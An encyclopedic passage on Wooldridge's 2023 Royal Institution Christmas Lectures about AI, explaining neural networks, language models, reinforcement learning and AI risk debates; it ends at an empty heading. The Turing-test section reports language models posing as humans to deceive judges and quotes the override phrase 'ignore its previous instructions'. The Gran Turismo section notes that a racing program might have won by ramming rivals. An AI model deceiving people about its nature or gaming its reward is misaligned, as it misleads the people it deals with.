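# The Truth About AI: Michael Wooldridge's 2023 Royal Institution Christmas Lectures

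## Why the 2023 Christmas Lectures were about AI

*The Truth About AI* is a series of three lectures on artificial intelligence (AI) that Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, gave in London in December 2023. They were that year's Christmas Lectures, the science lectures for young people that the Royal Institution, a British science charity, has held since 1825, except for a break during the Second World War. Wooldridge explained how AI programs learn, showed where people already use them and discussed fears about the technology, including the fear that it might threaten human survival. The BBC showed the lectures between Christmas and New Year. Over the course of 2023, the fear that AI might threaten human survival had spread from specialists to newspapers and governments.

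### The Christmas Lectures

The earliest record of the lectures is an 1825 advertisement in *The Times*, which the institution reproduces in its *Timeline of the CHRISTMAS LECTURES*. John Millington, the Royal Institution's professor of mechanics, gave the first series, on natural philosophy, roughly what schools now teach as physics. According to Duncan's *200 years of the Christmas Lectures*, Millington gave 22 lectures, 15 over the Christmas holiday and the rest at Easter.

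Broadcasters usually credit the more famous Michael Faraday. The BBC's listing for *How to Build an Intelligent Machine* (2023), the first of Wooldridge's lectures, names the physicist and chemist as founder of the series, and *Royal Institution Christmas Lectures*, from the production company Windfall Films, says he gave the first lectures in 1825. The Royal Institution's press office also credited him when it announced the 2023 series, but the institution's historians disagree. According to Duncan, the institution's managers decided to start the lectures, and Faraday, saying he was busy, left the first two seasons to Millington and to John Wallis, who taught astronomy. The Royal Institution's *The origin of the CHRISTMAS LECTURES* also lists Millington first and Faraday two years later, in 1827.

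The error is understandable, because Faraday did much to shape the lectures. He presented 19 series between 1827 and 1860, shortened the course to about six lectures and built them around live demonstrations. His most famous series, on the chemistry of a burning candle, became a book that has never gone out of print.

In 1936, the BBC's new television service showed a brief preview of that year's Christmas Lectures, by G. I. Taylor on ships. Duncan counts this preview as the BBC's first science broadcast. A few more series appeared on television after the war, but the lectures have been televised every year only since 1966, when BBC Two, then under David Attenborough, commissioned a complete series from the engineer Eric Laithwaite. The University of Oxford's *2023 Royal Institution Christmas Lectures* gives the target audience as ages 11 to 17 and the viewing figures as 3 million a year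 on BBC Four and iPlayer, the BBC's streaming service.

Earlier Christmas Lectures had also covered AI. Kevin Warwick's *Rise of the Robots*, in 2000, included a lecture called "Things that think", and Chris Bishop's 2008 series on computing discussed the difficulty of creating AI. By 2023, many of the children in the audience could use a fluent AI program at home.

### The lecturer

The Christmas Lectures had influenced Wooldridge himself. In an interview with BBC Science Focus before the series, *‘Would you swear at ChatGPT if it had a head?’*, he recalled watching the astronomer Carl Sagan's 1977 lectures on the planets, given when Wooldridge was eleven.

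Wooldridge's research concerns multi-agent systems, in which several AI programs cooperate or compete. For example, two people might each have a program that arranges their meetings. The programs must agree even though their owners want different things, and each program may do better by misreporting what its owner would accept. Researchers need logic, game theory (the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices) and social choice theory (the study of how to combine many preferences into one decision) to work out what such programs will do and to design rules under which they behave well. Wooldridge wrote a doctoral thesis on the logic of these systems in the early 1990s, became a professor at Liverpool and moved to Oxford in 2012. His speciality was thus quite different from the neural networks behind ChatGPT, which consist of many simple connected units and learn by adjusting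 the strengths of the connections.

According to the Royal Institution's *Meet the 2023 Lecturer*, Wooldridge headed Oxford's computer science department from 2014 to 2021. When he gave the lectures, he was Director for AI at the Alan Turing Institute in London, the national institute for data science and AI, and editor-in-chief of the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. He had won the British Computer Society's Lovelace Medal in 2020 and a teaching award from the Association for the Advancement of AI in 2021.

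He had also written for lay readers. Two of his nine books are popular introductions to AI: a short illustrated volume in the Ladybird Expert series (2018) and *The Road to Conscious Machines* (2020). Both came out before ChatGPT and the sudden public interest in AI.

### The debate of 2023

The San Francisco company OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The chatbot was built with machine learning, which means adjusting a program to fit examples or feedback instead of writing every rule by hand. It uses a large language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next.

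ChatGPT spread very fast, though early estimates of how fast differ widely. Hu (2023), in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*, reported an estimate by the bank UBS, based on a web-traffic firm's data, that 100 million people used ChatGPT in January 2023, two months after its launch. TikTok needed nine months to reach the same number, according to ITIF's *OpenAI's ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok's or Instagram's* (2023). The programmer Willison (2023), in *19th February 2023*, put more trust in a press report that cited two people with knowledge of the figures and gave a total of just over 30 million users. The BBC still used the 100 million figure to advertise the lectures in December. By then it was if anything too low, since the South Korean reporter 문 (2026), in *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성*, dates the first 100 million *weekly* users to about a year after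 the launch. OpenAI announced more than a billion active users in July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026).

The first of the year's two open letters, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies. Dated 22 March, the letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to cover every important developer, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not act quickly. During the pause, developers and independent experts were to write shared safety rules that outsiders could audit. The letter also called for lasting measures: regulators with real powers, tracking of large pools of computing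 power, watermarks on AI-made material and legal liability for harm.

They asked for a halt only to the race towards ever larger and less predictable models, not to AI research in general. Their concerns included propaganda, lost jobs and the prospect of "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The last of these is a concern about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability across most intellectual tasks.

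Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories within a week, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generation company Stability AI. Computing's *1000 researchers, CEOs* also listed the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. The total eventually passed 31,000.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research and advocacy group, published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signatories hold that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Such a risk is called existential, a term that also covers risks of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. The statement contains no specific proposals, such as a pause, a regulator or a deadline. The organisers said that people found it hard to voice concern about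 the worst outcomes, and that they wanted to publicise how many experts shared that concern.

Because the statement proposed no remedy, people with very different interests could sign it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, alongside the heads of three companies building the most advanced systems: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. Russell and Mostaque signed both texts. Wooldridge signed neither, though one signatory of the second, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, gave the Alan Turing Institute as one of her affiliations.

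On 1 and 2 November 2023, the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the country house where Alan Turing and others broke German ciphers during the Second World War. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, agreed a joint text, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They recognised a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable general-purpose models, and were particularly worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also listed fairness, privacy, bias and deceptive content among the issues to address.

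Their commitments were modest compared with the demands made in March. The governments agreed to study the risks together, develop national policies suited to those risks, and meet again. They asked developers to be open about how they would measure and limit dangerous capabilities, but they set no limit on training and created no penalties. The UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023) named South Korea and France as the next hosts and mentioned a new British AI Safety Institute. Ministers also told the UK Parliament that Bengio would lead an international report on the state of the science.

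The Royal Institution chose its subject before the summit. In *Ri targets highest-ever number of Christmas Lectures livestream venues* (2023), it promised to name the lecturer and the topic in late August, about three months after the extinction statement. Wooldridge told Lab News, in *Looking under the hood of AI*, that jobs, ethics and controlling AI's rapid development had been strong themes at a recent youth summit at the institution.

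### Fact and fiction

The lectures' stated purpose was to help viewers answer a question posed in the Royal Institution's announcement, *The truth about Artificial Intelligence to be revealed in CHRISTMAS LECTURES* (2023): "But what should we believe?" Tom Coveney, who commissioned science programmes for the BBC, said there that hardly a day passed without a shocking headline or a television drama about AI, and that people without a doctorate in computer science could struggle to tell science fact from science fiction. Wooldridge told the University of Oxford that he hoped the lectures would help viewers find their way through a "most hyped" area of science.

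In interviews around the series, Wooldridge said he wanted to "demystify" AI, by which he meant both explaining how the programs work and calming people down. He told Lab News that anyone who looks at how AI works will find a tool comparable to a calculator, not a mind, and that knowing this makes the technology's rapid advance less daunting. He went further in BBC Science Focus, saying he hoped to show "that there's nothing to be afraid of with AI", although in the same interview he said he wanted children to be aware of the risks. *Michael Wooldridge on AI and sentient robots*, an episode of the BBC radio programme The Life Scientific, reported his belief that the most common fears were "misplaced" and drew attention from present dangers such as deepfakes, which are realistic images, videos or voices of people made or altered by AI.

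The Royal Institution was more guarded. Its page for the series describes the fears as "some justified, others not", and the dangers it lists for discussion range from machines that pick up human prejudices to the possibility that AI might be a risk to humanity.

Explaining how a machine works does not show that it is harmless. Hinton and Bengio understood neural networks as well as anyone, yet they had signed the extinction statement in May. A child who learned from the lectures how a language model predicts the next word would understand much more about ChatGPT, but would need further arguments to decide whether Hinton or Wooldridge was right about AI's long-term risks.

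### Production and broadcast

The Royal Institution and Windfall Films produced the series for the BBC, with Zara Powell as series producer and David Dugan as executive producer. The Open University, Britain's distance-learning university, co-produced the lectures for the first time, according to its *Watch this year's Royal Institution Christmas Lectures*. Its computing lecturer Mike Richards advised on the content. CGI, a large IT and business consultancy, sponsored the lectures under a three-year deal as title partner. In the Royal Institution (2023) announcement of the deal, CGI's British president, Tara McGeehan, spoke of enlarging the pool of talent CGI recruits from.

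Demand for seats in the London theatre was more than 20 times the supply, so the institution arranged to stream the filming live to partner venues around the United Kingdom, from Aberdeen to Exeter. It aimed for at least 20 venues. It scheduled the filming for 12, 14 and 16 December, and one venue, Cambridge Museum of Technology (2023), took bookings for the three lectures in order on those dates. BBC Four showed one lecture an evening at 8 pm, on the dates listed in Live Science's *How to watch the Royal Institution Christmas Lectures online and on TV*.

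| Lecture | Filming | First broadcast |
|---|---|---|
| 1. How to Build an Intelligent Machine | 12 December 2023 | 26 December 2023 |
| 2. My AI Life | 14 December 2023 | 27 December 2023 |
| 3. The Future of AI: Dream or a Nightmare? | 16 December 2023 | 28 December 2023 |

Viewers outside Britain could watch on the Royal Institution's YouTube channel from 29 December.

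## The first two lectures: how machines learn and what they are used for

The first lecture opened with Ai-Da, a robot with a lifelike woman's face, painting Wooldridge's portrait. Ai-Da also talked with him, according to the Ai-Da project's website. The Royal Institution's *The Truth about AI 1/3* lists the art dealer Aidan Meller, who devised Ai-Da, as a contributor. Ai-Da was an odd choice for Wooldridge, who had told BBC Science Focus that AI "should never be presented as if it's a human being", although a painting robot does catch a child's attention quickly.

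### The Turing test, on stage and in 2025

Alan Turing, tired of arguments about whether a machine could ever really think, proposed the imitation game in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine, and both try to convince the judge that they are the person. If judges cannot reliably pick out the human, the machine passes.

The children in the theatre played a live version, which the Royal Institution called "high stakes". Wooldridge had described the plan on 6 December in a separate evening talk, the Royal Institution's *What's the future for generative AI?* (2023). According to VoiceTube's transcript, he said the audience would try to tell a large language model from a teenage child, and that the contest had been closer in trials than people might expect. The Royal Institution's summaries of the lecture do not give the result.

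One game in a theatre could not settle much, since the outcome depends on the particular child, model and questions. Jones and Bergen (2025) ran 1,023 games for *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, half of them as the judge. The judge chatted with a person and a program on a split screen for five minutes, then chose the one that seemed human.

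The programs were three language models and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple hand-written rules. Some models received a short instruction to convince the judge that they were human, along with background information such as recent news. Others also received the persona of a shy young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table gives the share of games in which the judge took the program for the human. Random guessing would produce 50%.

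| Program | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Judges chose GPT-4.5, playing its persona, as the human more often than they chose the real people it competed against. A 50% result could simply mean that judges were not trying, but these judges usually recognized ELIZA, the weak program, as a machine.

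Without the persona, the same GPT-4.5 fooled judges about half as often. Judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were most accurate when they said something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions. Jones and Bergen say the test measures whether a program can stand in for a person without anyone noticing, which is a practical worry for anyone who deals with strangers online. It is weaker evidence of general intelligence. Wooldridge had said much the same in the December talk, where he called the test "a historical note" that examines only a small part of intelligence.

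### Living neurons and containers of liquid

To introduce neural networks, Wooldridge showed the audience real nerve cells, or neurons. *Culturing neurons in time for the Royal Institution Christmas Lectures* (2023), by the biotechnology company bit.bio, reports that researchers at King's College London grew the cells for 12 days and sent them by taxi to an incubator at the Royal Institution. Nikon engineers built a microscope in the basement, and the audience watched the cells firing on a big screen. Arjuna Nagendran, a neurologist at the London hospital trust UCLH, also took part in this lecture (UCLH, 2023).

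A living neuron receives signals from other neurons and, if the combined signal is strong enough, sends a pulse to the cells it connects to. An artificial neuron imitates this with arithmetic. Smith (2024) reported in *The Truth about AI* that the lecture demonstrated the process by filling containers with liquid, with enough liquid activating the "neuron". The containers represented a simple network for classification, or sorting inputs into categories.

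Suppose a neuron is to recognise tabby cats. It has three inputs, for whiskers, pointed ears and stripes, and each is 1 if a photograph shows the feature and 0 if not. Each input has a weight, the strength of its connection: 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9. The neuron multiplies each input by its weight, adds the results and fires if the total reaches a threshold of 1. A photograph with whiskers and pointed ears but no stripes gives

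1 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.9 = 1.1

and the neuron fires. But the photograph shows a fox, so the neuron should have stayed silent. A simple training rule lowers the weight of every input that was on by 0.1. Whiskers drop to 0.5 and ears to 0.4, while stripes stay at 0.9 because that input was off and did not contribute to the mistake. The fox now scores 0.9, below the threshold. A tabby cat, with all three features, scores 1.8 and still makes the neuron fire. If the neuron had wrongly stayed silent, the rule would have raised the weights instead.

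Useful networks contain many layers of such neurons, each feeding its output to the next. Their neurons usually respond by degrees instead of switching fully on or off, so a training program can use calculus to work out how much a small change in each weight would reduce the error in the final output, and adjust all the weights together. In the VoiceTube transcript, Wooldridge's example is a network that recognises Turing's face. Programmers show it photographs paired with the correct name, a method called supervised learning. One neuron near the input might respond only to a red dot, and the next to a group of neighbouring red dots.

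The liquid makes the threshold easy to see and shows that the neuron understands nothing about cats. However, pouring can only add to a total, while a network also needs negative weights so that an input such as "wheels" can count against a cat. In a real network, training produces the features instead of a person choosing whiskers or stripes, and researchers often struggle to say what a given neuron responds to.

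The comparison with brain cells explains where the idea of artificial neural networks came from. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts noticed in the 1940s that networks of neurons resembled electrical circuits. The comparison also helps beginners see how simple units could do something complicated when many work together. But living neurons communicate through chemicals and precisely timed pulses, and nobody has shown that brains learn by the calculation that trains artificial networks. So bit.bio went too far when it wrote that the cells demonstrated how machine learning models "are based on the natural workings of the human brain". Wooldridge said in the December talk that researchers take inspiration from brains and are not trying to build artificial ones.

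In the same talk, Wooldridge made a misleading comparison between GPT-3 and the human brain. GPT-3, the 2020 model from which OpenAI developed ChatGPT, has 175 billion parameters, and he called this not far from the number of neurons in a human brain, about 86 billion. Almost all of a network's parameters are weights on the connections between its artificial neurons, so it is fairer to compare them with the connections between neurons in a brain. At only a thousand connections per neuron, a brain would have 86 trillion connections, nearly 500 times the number of parameters in GPT-3.

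### Drones and the need for examples

The lecture then moved from single neurons to a whole machine. According to the Royal Institution, the audience watched drones learning to recognise structures in the theatre and fly through them without a pilot. Such a drone has to estimate from a camera image where the opening is, then use that estimate to steer. Engineers can train a network to do the first step using images in which they have already marked the opening. They compare the network's answer with the mark and adjust the weights, as with the fox.

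A drone flying through a hoop shows learning more vividly than a table of weights could. But the drone may have learned only what these structures look like under these lights, even though its flight could suggest that it understands what an opening is. Wooldridge gave a good example of this problem in the December talk. A Tesla's display showed a stream of stop signs rushing towards the car because the lorry ahead was carrying a load of them. The training data had apparently never included stop signs on a lorry.

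### How ChatGPT produces text

ChatGPT also depends on examples, but nobody has to label them, because the right answer is the next word, which is already in the text. The Open University's *The Royal Institution Xmas Lectures 2023* (2023) records that Wooldridge explained large language models in the first lecture. He had promised games to show how they work. In the December talk, he compared them with the autocomplete on a phone. When he starts a message to his wife with "I'm going to be", the phone suggests "late" or "in the pub", because he has often written those words.

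In 100 earlier messages that begin this way, the next word might be "late" in 60, "in" in 30 and "home" in 10. A program that always chose the most common word would write "late", while one that chose in proportion to the counts would write "in" about three times in ten. After adding "in" to the message, the program would predict again, perhaps producing "the" and then "pub". ChatGPT builds its answers in the same way, one piece at a time, though its pieces are often parts of words.

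Counting fails when a message contains a phrase that nobody has written before, so a language model uses a neural network to calculate the probabilities from all the preceding text. The word "late" should become much more likely after "The train has broken down, so I'm going to be". These models use the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. It is good at this task because it calculates how much each earlier word should affect the prediction. During training, a program hides the next word of a real text, checks what probability the network gave that word and adjusts the weights to make it a little more likely next time.

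GPT-3's developers did this with about 500 billion words, many of them from the web. Wooldridge told the December audience that someone reading a thousand words an hour would need more than a thousand years to read them all. At that rate, it would take about 57,000 years without sleep. A child learns to talk from far fewer words, which is another reason not to take the brain comparison literally.

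The autocomplete comparison is most useful for explaining mistakes. One early model stated that Wooldridge had been an undergraduate at Cambridge, which was false. The model predicted likely text rather than looking up the fact in a database, and many biographies of Oxford professors mention Oxford or Cambridge. Fluent, plausible errors like this are hard to notice, so Wooldridge advised users to check anything important.

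The comparison with a phone's autocomplete is a much worse guide to what language models can do, because the way a model produces words does not by itself show how complex the calculation behind each word is. To predict the next word well, a network may have to do things that a phone keyboard cannot. In the December talk, Wooldridge gave the example of a puzzle about height. Harry is two inches shorter than Dick, who is three inches shorter than Tom, and the question is how much taller Tom is than Harry. GPT-3 correctly answered five inches, although nobody had trained it specifically for such questions. Wooldridge was amazed by these unplanned abilities, yet in the same talk he said that ChatGPT had no more intelligence than a phone's autocomplete, and no mind or reasoning at all.

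Describing training only as next-word prediction leaves out a good part of why current chatbots behave as they do. ChatGPT's developers also used people's ratings of its answers to make helpful replies more likely. Since 2024, developers have also rewarded models for reaching correct answers through long series of written steps.

The first lecture also discussed whether such tools could one day help people understand animals. One contributor was the biologist and film-maker Tom Mustill, who, according to the University of Oxford, works with Project CETI, an attempt to translate whale sounds. A network could learn to predict the next click in a recording just as it predicts the next word. To find out what the click means, researchers would still need to know what the whales were doing when they made it.

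### A dog, a board game and a racing driver

In the second lecture, Wooldridge used a dog to help explain reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. The organisers had told him that having a dog was a tradition of the Christmas Lectures. The Royal Institution's *The Truth about AI 2/3* names her as Freya and credits a handler, Kaitlin, from Encore Dogs. A dog that gets a treat for sitting becomes more likely to sit. In a program, the reward is a number, and the program keeps an estimate of how much reward each action will bring.

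Suppose that sitting always earns a reward of 1 and that the program's first estimate is 0. After each attempt, the program corrects half of its error:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.5 × (reward − old estimate)

After the first reward, the estimate rises from 0 to 0.5. The next error is 0.5, so the estimate rises by 0.25 to 0.75, and after a third reward it reaches 0.875. The steps shrink as the estimate gets closer to the actual reward. If the treats stopped when the estimate was 0.75, the next attempt would halve it to 0.375. The program must also try other actions now and then, or it might never discover that rolling over earns two treats.

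Most interesting tasks do not reward each action immediately. A player of the board game Go may make more than a hundred moves before learning whether they led to a win. Programs deal with this by passing estimates backwards. If a position has an estimated value of 0.75, a move that leads to it also has value, even without an immediate reward. Under the same rule, the estimate for the earlier position would rise from 0 to 0.375. Over many games, the results come to affect the estimates for the opening moves.

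AlphaGo, from the London company DeepMind, used this idea on a large scale. DeepMind's researchers first trained a neural network to imitate moves from human games, then improved it by having versions of it play one another. A second network estimated who was likely to win from a given position, and a search program used both networks to look ahead along the most promising moves. In 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, contributes to the second lecture.

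So is Kaushik Subramanian of Sony AI, whose team trained a program called Gran Turismo Sophy to drive in the PlayStation racing game *Gran Turismo*. The program practised in the game and beat some of the best human players in 2021. Sony's researchers rewarded it for progress around the track and subtracted points for leaving the course or hitting other cars. Without those penalties, ramming a rival could have been a good way to win. Wooldridge had told BBC Science Focus that he hoped to bring up children from the audience to play against some of the most advanced game AI in the world.

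The dog makes the effect of reward easy to remember, but she already knows a lot about people and food, and she can learn a trick from a few treats. A program that starts with random actions may need millions of attempts. Games suit this kind of learning because a program can replay them freely and get an exact score. A hospital cannot let a program try bad treatments on patients until it finds a good one, and good health is harder to measure than a lap time.

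### Medicine and AlphaFold

The lecture's medical examples included software for planning cancer treatment and for monitoring Parkinson's disease, which affects movement. One contributor was Rory Cellan-Jones, a former BBC technology correspondent who lives with Parkinson's. In *My Day in the Living Lab*, he describes a session of nearly five hours at a research centre, where scientists watched him walk, stand up from a chair and rapidly open and close a hand. Software that found telltale patterns in everyday movement could make some of this testing easier. Another contributor, Rutger Zietsma, came from Manus Neurodynamica. Campelo Delgado (2021) reported in *Manus Raises £1.2M to Launch NeuroMotor Pen, Tool for Early Diagnosis* that the company had raised money to launch a digital pen.

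The second lecture's main scientific example was AlphaFold, which DeepMind began developing in 2016, the year of AlphaGo's victory. The chemist Rivka Isaacson used a robotic model to explain the biology, according to King's College London's *King's Chemist joins science greats in prestigious Royal Institution Christmas Lecture* (2023). A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, and it works only if it folds into the right shape. Misfolded proteins play a part in diseases such as Parkinson's. Biologists can easily read the order of the amino acids, but finding the shape is much harder. A chain may contain thousands of amino acids and could fold in an enormous number of ways, according to Scientific American's *One of the Biggest Problems in Biology Has Finally Been Solved*.

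AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from the order of its amino acids. DeepMind trained it on many thousands of proteins whose shapes scientists had already worked out by experiment. AlphaFold also compares related proteins from different species. If the 80th amino acid in the chain tends to change whenever the 12th does, the two probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one of two touching amino acids requires a matching change in the other. AlphaFold combines many such clues into a three-dimensional structure and estimates how reliable each part is.

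The lecture introduced games as a training ground for AI before discussing AlphaFold, and DeepMind did draw on its experience with games when it built AlphaFold. But AlphaFold learned mainly through supervised training, like the face-recognition network, rather than by playing and winning, as AlphaGo did. That training depended on decades of laboratory work by other scientists.

Hassabis and DeepMind's John Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold. The other half went to David Baker for designing new proteins by computer. PubSci (2025), a series of science talks in a London pub, then invited Isaacson to explain how "gaming AI" had helped to win a Nobel. The prize confirms the lecture's judgement that AlphaFold was an important advance. The Royal Institution's forecast that AlphaFold "will revolutionise the creation of new drugs" is harder to fulfil. A protein's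 predicted shape can show chemists where a drug might attach, but they must still find a suitable molecule and test whether it is safe and works in patients.

### The audience's artwork

The final subject was image generation, for which the audience made a collaborative artwork with the artist Eric Drass, also known as shardcore. Many image generators of the time, including DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, used a method called diffusion. To train one, programmers take a captioned picture and add random noise, like the speckle on an untuned television. The network receives the noisy picture and the caption, and predicts the noise that was added. If a dot had a brightness of 0.5 and the noise raised it to 0.8, the correct prediction is 0.3. If the network predicts 0.2, the error is 0.1, and the training program adjusts the network's weights to reduce it.

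To make a new picture, the generator starts with noise and a written request, such as "a dog in the snow". It predicts the noise, removes some of it and repeats the process. Because the network was trained on many captioned pictures, each step brings the image closer to matching the request. The generator does not piece the image together from stored pictures, although generators can reproduce some of their training pictures almost exactly.

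Wooldridge then asked whether the creator of such a picture is the AI, the person who set it to work or the artists whose work it learned from. The same question applies to Ai-Da's portrait. Drass returned to it the next summer in the Royal Society's *Talk* (2024), when discussing what machine creativity means for human artists.

The person who writes the request has the simplest claim to the picture, at least if they choose, reject and refine the results. The AI's claim is the weakest, since it had no purpose of its own in making the picture. The artists' claim is the hardest to judge. Wooldridge described a similar problem in the December talk, imagining fake Harry Potter books flooding the internet a day after J. K. Rowling's first novel appeared. The fakes might copy none of her sentences but still exploit her years of work on a style and a world.

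It may be impossible to pay artists according to how much their work contributed to each image. In September 2026 AIhub, a website about AI research, reported on a method for removing individual training examples from a generator. The researchers found that as the training collection grows, the link between particular examples and particular outputs disappears. One picture among billions may therefore make almost no difference to the result, even though the generator could not exist without the whole collection.

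## The third lecture, and how the series was received

### A ride in a driverless car

For the last lecture, Wooldridge rode in a driverless car. According to the Royal Institution, he looked at how such a car senses its surroundings and how AI helps it improve with experience. The Royal Institution's *The Truth about AI 3/3* credits ten contributors, starting with Paul Newman of Oxa, an Oxford company that makes software for driverless vehicles. Newman led the University of Oxford's mobile robotics group from 2005 to 2017, and the university's *Creating vehicles that drive themselves* credits him with laying the foundations of Britain's driverless car initiative.

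A driverless car has to work out where it is and what is around it, then predict what everything will do next. Many such cars use lidar, which fires pulses of laser light and times the reflections. If a reflection returns after 200 billionths of a second, the light has travelled 60 metres, so the object is 30 metres away. Lidar detects the shape of things but not their colour, so the car also needs cameras to read a traffic light. A neural network trained on labelled examples then sorts the shapes into cars, cyclists and pedestrians. If a cyclist is 30 metres away and half a second later only 27, the gap is closing at 6 metres a second, and at that rate the two will meet in 4.5 seconds. Predicting whether the cyclist is about to turn is much harder.

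A car can find its position by comparing what its sensors detect with recordings from earlier drives. Newman's group developed this kind of navigation, which needs no beacons or other roadside equipment. A street looks different at dusk or in snow, so the car keeps several recordings of each place and adds another when none of them matches. Its navigation therefore improves with practice. The network that recognises pedestrians improves less directly. Engineers collect difficult scenes from many cars, retrain the network, test it and send the new version to the whole fleet.

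The Royal Institution wrote that many AI researchers believe removing human drivers will eventually make the streets much safer. Three years later, there is good evidence for this from Waymo, Google's sister company, which runs driverless taxis in American cities. Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) that Waymo had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had.

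The same month, California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which reported no collisions or injuries, then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept its cars running on city streets. A driverless car can be safer than a human driver on average and still make a mistake that hardly any human would make, because its training data contain millions of ordinary junctions but very few police roadblocks or, as in Wooldridge's example, lorries full of stop signs.

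### Bias

The lecture then turned to bias and how to avoid creating AI that favours people who resemble its creators. The Royal Institution does not say which guest discussed which subject, but this subject would have suited Sue Black of Durham University. Digital Science's *A good time to be working on AI* (2023) describes her as a computer scientist who led the campaign to save Bletchley Park and founded TechMums, which teaches mothers computing skills. A different Sue Black, a forensic scientist, gave the Christmas Lectures the previous year.

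An automatic soap dispenser shows how bias can arise without any prejudice. It shines a light and releases soap if enough light bounces back. Suppose that pale hands give readings of 60 or more and dark hands give readings of 30 to 45. An empty basin usually gives a reading below 30, but glare pushes 40 of every 100 empty readings into the range from 30 to 45. The designers test two thresholds on 200 examples and keep the one that makes fewer mistakes. With a threshold of 50, the dispenser misses every dark hand, while with a threshold of 30 it detects every hand but also releases soap whenever there is glare.

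| Examples | Mistakes at threshold 50 | Mistakes at threshold 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 95 pale hands, 5 dark hands, 100 empty basins | 5 | 40 |
| 50 pale hands, 50 dark hands, 100 empty basins | 50 | 40 |

With the first set of examples, the designers choose 50. Their dispenser is right 97.5% of the time but never works for anyone with dark skin. With the second set, they choose 30, and the dispenser works for everybody but wastes some soap. The designers could have found the fault in the first version by counting mistakes separately for each group, though somebody would still have had to decide how much wasted soap is acceptable.

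In an online chat for schools after the lectures, recorded in I'm Scientist's *Ri CHRISTMAS LECTURES 2023* (2024), one pupil asked how AI could be biased against people when it has no personality of its own. A scientist replied that AI can only replicate the biases people give it. That is a good short answer, but it could suggest that somebody must have been prejudiced. The dispenser's designers may have had no opinion about skin colour, but they had too few examples of dark hands.

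### Fake news and echo chambers

An echo chamber is an online setting in which people mostly meet opinions like their own. Wooldridge explored how AI can help to create echo chambers and so encourage extreme views. The programs that choose posts for a social media feed usually learn from what people click on. If someone clicks on 60% of the posts from one political side and 40% of those from the other, a program that always shows the kind of post more likely to be clicked will fill the whole feed with the first side, even though the person's preference is mild. Real programs mix in other material, but they also favour whatever gets clicks.

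The evidence that such feeds make people more extreme is weaker than the evidence for the dangers of bias. In an experiment around the 2020 American election, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut like-minded material in the feeds of some 23,000 Facebook users by about a third. After three months, they found no measurable change in the users' political attitudes. Three months is short compared with years of scrolling, so the experiment does not rule out a longer-term effect.

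Vian Bakir, professor of journalism and political communication at Bangor University, discussed disinformation with Wooldridge for about six minutes, according to Bangor University's *BBC/Royal Institution Christmas Lectures 2023 on AI*. Many countries were due to vote in 2024, and her role was to name the main problem that AI posed for politics. In a written reflection on the segment, Bakir picked out micro-targeting, in which advertisers use software to profile people from their data trails and send each of them a message that suits their hopes and fears when they seem easiest to persuade.

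Bakir sees some good in micro-targeting, which can reach young adults and others who often do not vote, and can tell people about issues that matter to them. But only the targeted people see the message, so if it is false, journalists and political opponents may never learn of it and be able to rebut it. Her worst examples are attempts to keep people from voting. In 2016, she writes, Donald Trump's digital campaign used a Facebook advertising tool to find people who did not support him and sent them negative messages to discourage them from voting. The reported targets were idealistic white liberals, young women and African Americans.

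These examples show that campaigns tried to influence people this way, but not that they succeeded. They also come from before ChatGPT, when somebody still had to write each version of a message, whereas a language model can write thousands for very little money. Even so, the worst fears did not come true in the elections of 2024. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute counted only 16 viral cases of AI-made disinformation or deepfakes during the British general election campaign and found no evidence that they affected the result.

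### Deepfakes

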